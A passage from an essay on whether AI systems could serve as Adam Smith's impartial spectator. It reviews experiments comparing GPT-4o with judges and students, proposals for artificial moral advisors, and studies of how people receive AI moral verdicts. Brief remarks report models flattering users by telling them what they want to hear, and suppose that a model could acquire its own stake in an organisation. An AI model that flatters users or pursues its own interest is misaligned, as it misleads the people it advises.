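| Upholding | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
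| Upholding | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o followed the earlier decision to some extent, upholding the conviction 22 percentage points less often when that decision favored reversing it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The students showed a similar pattern. The earlier decision had no significant effect on the judges, but they were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

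Only about eight judges saw each version, so the detailed results are uncertain. Nearly all of the judges' leniency toward Horvat appeared when the earlier decision went against him, and they upheld his conviction more often when that decision was in his favor. No sensible theory of judging predicts this pattern. The 25 runs of GPT-4o differ only by chance, so they are not equivalent to 25 judges. Posner and Saran treat them as a measure of how stable one model's decisions are.

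Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o to take the defendant's character into account, since real judges often do. Statistically, it still treated the two men alike. It often mentioned Horvat's good works and then dismissed them, writing in one case that they "might evoke some degree of sympathy" but did not lessen his guilt. The earlier decision no longer influenced its rulings, though it still cited precedent in 89 percent of its explanations. On average, its decisions moved slightly closer to the judges', but only because it followed the law less closely.

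### Impartial or insensitive

GPT-4o may have ignored the defendant's character because character was irrelevant, as an impartial judge should, or it may have failed to represent how people respond to character at all.

Another of Posner and Saran's tests helps to separate these. They asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, a task much closer to that of a sympathy model. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. If 25 judges had voted in the proportions in the table, the numbers would have been 10, 25, 21 and 22. So few judges took part that nobody could have predicted those exact figures. But a system that disregards sympathy on principle can still expect judges to be more lenient toward Horvat. GPT-4o did not predict this, so it failed as a model of these judges.

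Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed some subtle cues. The trial judgment and the earlier decision were too long for it to process whole, so it worked from summaries of them. But by Posner and Saran's own account, the details about the defendant's character were only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Its remarks about Horvat's reconciliation work confirm that it had this information.

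Smith's theory supports GPT-4o on the appeal itself. He thought the rules of justice were exact, and a defendant's behavior after the war doesn't affect whether a statute requires specifically directed help. Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the man never had a guilty mind, but none of the judges gave that reason. If the judges' responses come from liking one man more than the other, a model of the *impartial* spectator ought not to copy them, even though this would make it less accurate about actual judges.

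Still, a system may ignore character on an appeal because it ignores character everywhere. Researchers could test this by giving it the same file twice, once to decide the appeal and once to choose a sentence, where remorse is a common reason for leniency. A system that disregarded Horvat's remorse on the appeal but weighed it in the sentence would be unbiased, while one that disregarded it both times would be insensitive, which Smith's spectator must not be.

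Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. But students can be worse judges overall and still better in one respect, just as a learner may stop at an empty crossing at night when an experienced driver rolls through. Posner and Saran argue more convincingly that judges who can depart from a rule can prevent absurd or cruel results, which a system that can't depart from it will sometimes produce. Still, it is hard to see what absurd result the judges prevented by going easier on the better-mannered defendant.

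Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at two randomness settings, and the results were inconsistent. In the eight runs where the model could read the full documents, it favored the sympathetic defendant three times, the unsympathetic one once, and neither four times. GPT-4.1 favored the sympathetic defendant at one setting and neither at the other, but an impartial judge's attitude to remorse shouldn't depend on such a setting.

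The judges' behavior doesn't generalize easily either. In a separate experiment about a car accident, 61 professional judges had to choose which state's law governed the damages, and neither the law nor sympathy had a measurable effect on their decisions. Language models mostly followed the law in that case, and sympathy again didn't affect their decisions.

### An adviser outside the person

Smith's spectator exists in a person's own imagination, but several authors have proposed giving at least part of his work to a machine. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) starts from three complaints about the inner spectator: he shares the biases of the society that formed him, nobody has a clear procedure for consulting him, and nobody can tell in advance whether his advice is justified.

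Tomczak thinks a machine could help with the inner spectator's bias because it can learn from a much wider range of lives than any one person encounters. Someone who has only worked in offices where managers mock their staff may have an inner spectator who finds the mockery normal. A system that has also learned from other workplaces could tell her that most people wouldn't. Tomczak wants the machine to supplement the inner spectator when people doubt their own judgment, and he leaves responsibility for the decision with them.

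He worries that a system that knows only the society it serves may repeat that society's faults back to it and so strengthen them. People also need to be able to question the system's advice, which requires explanations they can understand. Even then, when the machine and the inner spectator disagree, there may be no way to tell which is right. He also says that a spectator must understand emotions, "without which there cannot be true sympathy", and that the machine learning models of the time were far from doing so. His article doesn't make clear whether understanding emotions would require having them. If it doesn't, a sympathy model is the natural way to build what he describes.

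Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor takes its values from the user. In one of their examples, someone who cares about animals wants to buy eggs but has no time to investigate the farms, and the advisor tells her which eggs fit her principles. It can also ask about her principles and rank her options by how well they fit. Experts would set some basic limits so that it wouldn't recommend killing or stealing.

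They call the advisor a version of Firth's observer, but its impartiality is conditional, because the user can instruct it to favor someone. If the manager tells it that he values toughness and thinks embarrassment is good for junior staff, it may advise him that mocking the clerk fits his principles, if the basic limits allow it. A sympathy model would report that disinterested people would resent it. The advisor is more useful to someone who wants to live by her own values, but it can't replace Smith's spectator, whose job is partly to correct people who judge their own conduct too kindly.

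Giubilini and Savulescu also defend an advisor without emotions. In their view, emotions help people judge by quickly substituting for reasoning that people lack the time or ability to do, and by drawing attention to what matters morally in a situation. Both functions come with prejudices, as when disgust leads people to condemn homosexuality. A machine could do the reasoning directly and point out what matters without the disgust. It could also advise people when to be angry, for example at a serious injustice, and use sensors in their clothes to warn them when they are in no state to have an argument.

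Replacing the impartial spectator with an artificial advisor works best if emotions only supply information. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that emotions also have two functions a machine can't take over. If approving of something is an emotional attitude, as Hume thought, people need emotions to endorse the advisor's verdicts. They also usually need emotions to act on what they believe is right. Both functions belong to the person who receives the advice, so a system without feelings can still advise her.

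Rawls's impartial chooser has to set aside his own class, race and talents. *Justice After Identity* proposes that a language model, which has learned from descriptions of many different lives, might instead reach impartiality by adding identities together. The paper calls the result a "view from everywhere".

The paper explains why impartial-sounding answers would be poor evidence that a model reasons impartially. A model might give them because it reasons impartially, because it averages the opinions in its training data, because it repeats the outlook of educated English speakers, or because its developers rewarded it for talking about fairness. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could invent groups with unfamiliar names, such as Orins and Belans, and give each a certain income, level of health and exposure to risk. If the model's decisions changed when only the names were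 replaced with familiar ones, it would be responding to the names.

For Smith's purposes, lacking a standpoint also isn't enough. His spectator has to take up the clerk's position and then the manager's, and see how things look from each. A view that blended all positions might miss what the clerk has to put up with. According to the paper, a model with long-term goals and a role in an organization could also acquire a stake of its own. For instance, if the company judged its complaints system by how many cases it closed, the model might become another interested party.

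### Whether the work has to be one's own

Even a perfectly impartial adviser might be bad for the people who rely on it. The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that no machine can be Smith's spectator, because the spectator's essential work is the effort of stepping outside oneself. People practice this when they ask "what would others think if they saw me do this?" Asking ChatGPT what to do skips that effort, even if the answer is excellent, and the essay compares it to sending somebody else to the gym.

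The paper gives the example of a judge who hands sentencing decisions to an algorithm. She may get accurate estimates of who will reoffend, but she avoids the struggle with individual cases that would have made her wise. Another example is a small child who asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. An AI system could explain property and fairness better than most parents, but a parent's clumsy explanation teaches both parent and child something, because each has to try to understand how things look to the other.

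This argument is about how people develop, and it would hold even if a system's verdicts were always right. The essay supports it with Smith, Aristotle and familiar examples, such as drivers who follow a map into danger, but doesn't measure whether people who consult AI systems get worse at moral judgment. The claim is plausible, since most skills fade without practice. Experiments would have to establish how quickly moral judgment fades and how much consultation it takes.

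Smith's account also leaves more room for outside verdicts than the essay does. He thinks people acquire an inner spectator only because others react to what they do. A girl who learns from her friends' faces that her joke was cruel has received an outside verdict, and it helps her judge the next joke herself. So an outside verdict doesn't have to weaken the inner spectator, though it may if it arrives before the person has tried to reach their own.

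Giubilini and Savulescu reply to similar worries by pointing to cases where the advisor and the user disagree. Suppose the advisor tells a woman who wants to do as much good as possible that she should give away half her income. She may decide to give a third, or conclude that her principle was too demanding. Either way, the surprising advice has made her examine her principles and intuitions together, much as Sayre-McCord thinks people review their approvals. Giubilini and Savulescu add that the advisor respects her autonomy, since it bases its advice on her values and she can ignore it.

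The reply shows that an advisor can exercise people's judgment, but people who accept its advice without question won't exercise theirs. Whether they do depends largely on the procedure. The company could require the grievance officer to imagine both men's positions and write down her own figure before she sees the model's. If she writes 3 and the model predicts 5, she can consider why they differ. If she sees the 5 first, she may never find out that she would have said 3. Forming her own view first would take her perhaps ten minutes per case, which is much of the time the company hoped to save.

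### Imitated sympathy

A different problem arises when a system tells the clerk how sorry it is. In AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* (2025), Douglas Den Uyl asks whether such displays would be enough for what Smith calls the correspondence of sentiments. He assumes that a robot could show suitable emotions at suitable times, but he argues that correspondence is something two people do together. The clerk's friend raises her feeling while the clerk lowers his. Den Uyl compares this to bargaining, in which both sides move until they reach a price. Feelings that just happen to match involve no such effort, and he calls such a match "a repetition of self".

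He leaves open whether robots could ever take part in this, and says he knows too little about them to judge. In his limited experience, they tend to tell people what they want to hear. If the clerk says he is furious and the system replies that anyone would be, it has moved all the way to his position, and he has no reason to move. Smith's spectator would be more useful to the clerk because the spectator stops at 5.

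A sympathy model could estimate, without flattery, how far fair-minded people would go along with the clerk. Hearing the estimate might calm him, since he wants *their* sympathy and would now know how to get it. But the model itself isn't at 5, and he can't share a feeling with it as he can with the colleague who takes him out to lunch. If it expressed resentment on his behalf, that would suggest he has company when he may not. Den Uyl's standard therefore counts more against using such a system as a companion than against using it to report a verdict.

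### Whether people accept the verdict

An impartial verdict is of little use if the people involved reject it because of its source. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) ran a series of experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance, but were right less than 75 percent of the time.

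The participants showed no general preference for human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favored the machines' justifications. But they were less likely to agree with a judgment when they believed it came from AI, whether or not it did. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the research with 230 participants, also found that people preferred the models' moral assessments but showed the same bias. When Aharoni (2024) and several colleagues hid the source completely, 299 American adults similarly rated GPT-4's moral evaluations as better than those of humans.

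The participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so the label "AI" may not be what made them disagree. Somebody who dislikes a justification may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, and they suggest that people may expect such reasoning from AI. An experiment that attached the labels at random would show how much of the effect comes from the label.

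If the label does lower agreement, the clerk may dismiss a 5 from the model that he would have accepted from twenty strangers. The company could hide the source, but then he couldn't challenge the method, and he would have good reason to feel deceived if he found out. It would do better to tell him that the figure is a forecast of what people would feel and how often such forecasts have been right. If he still doubts it, the company can ask the twenty strangers.
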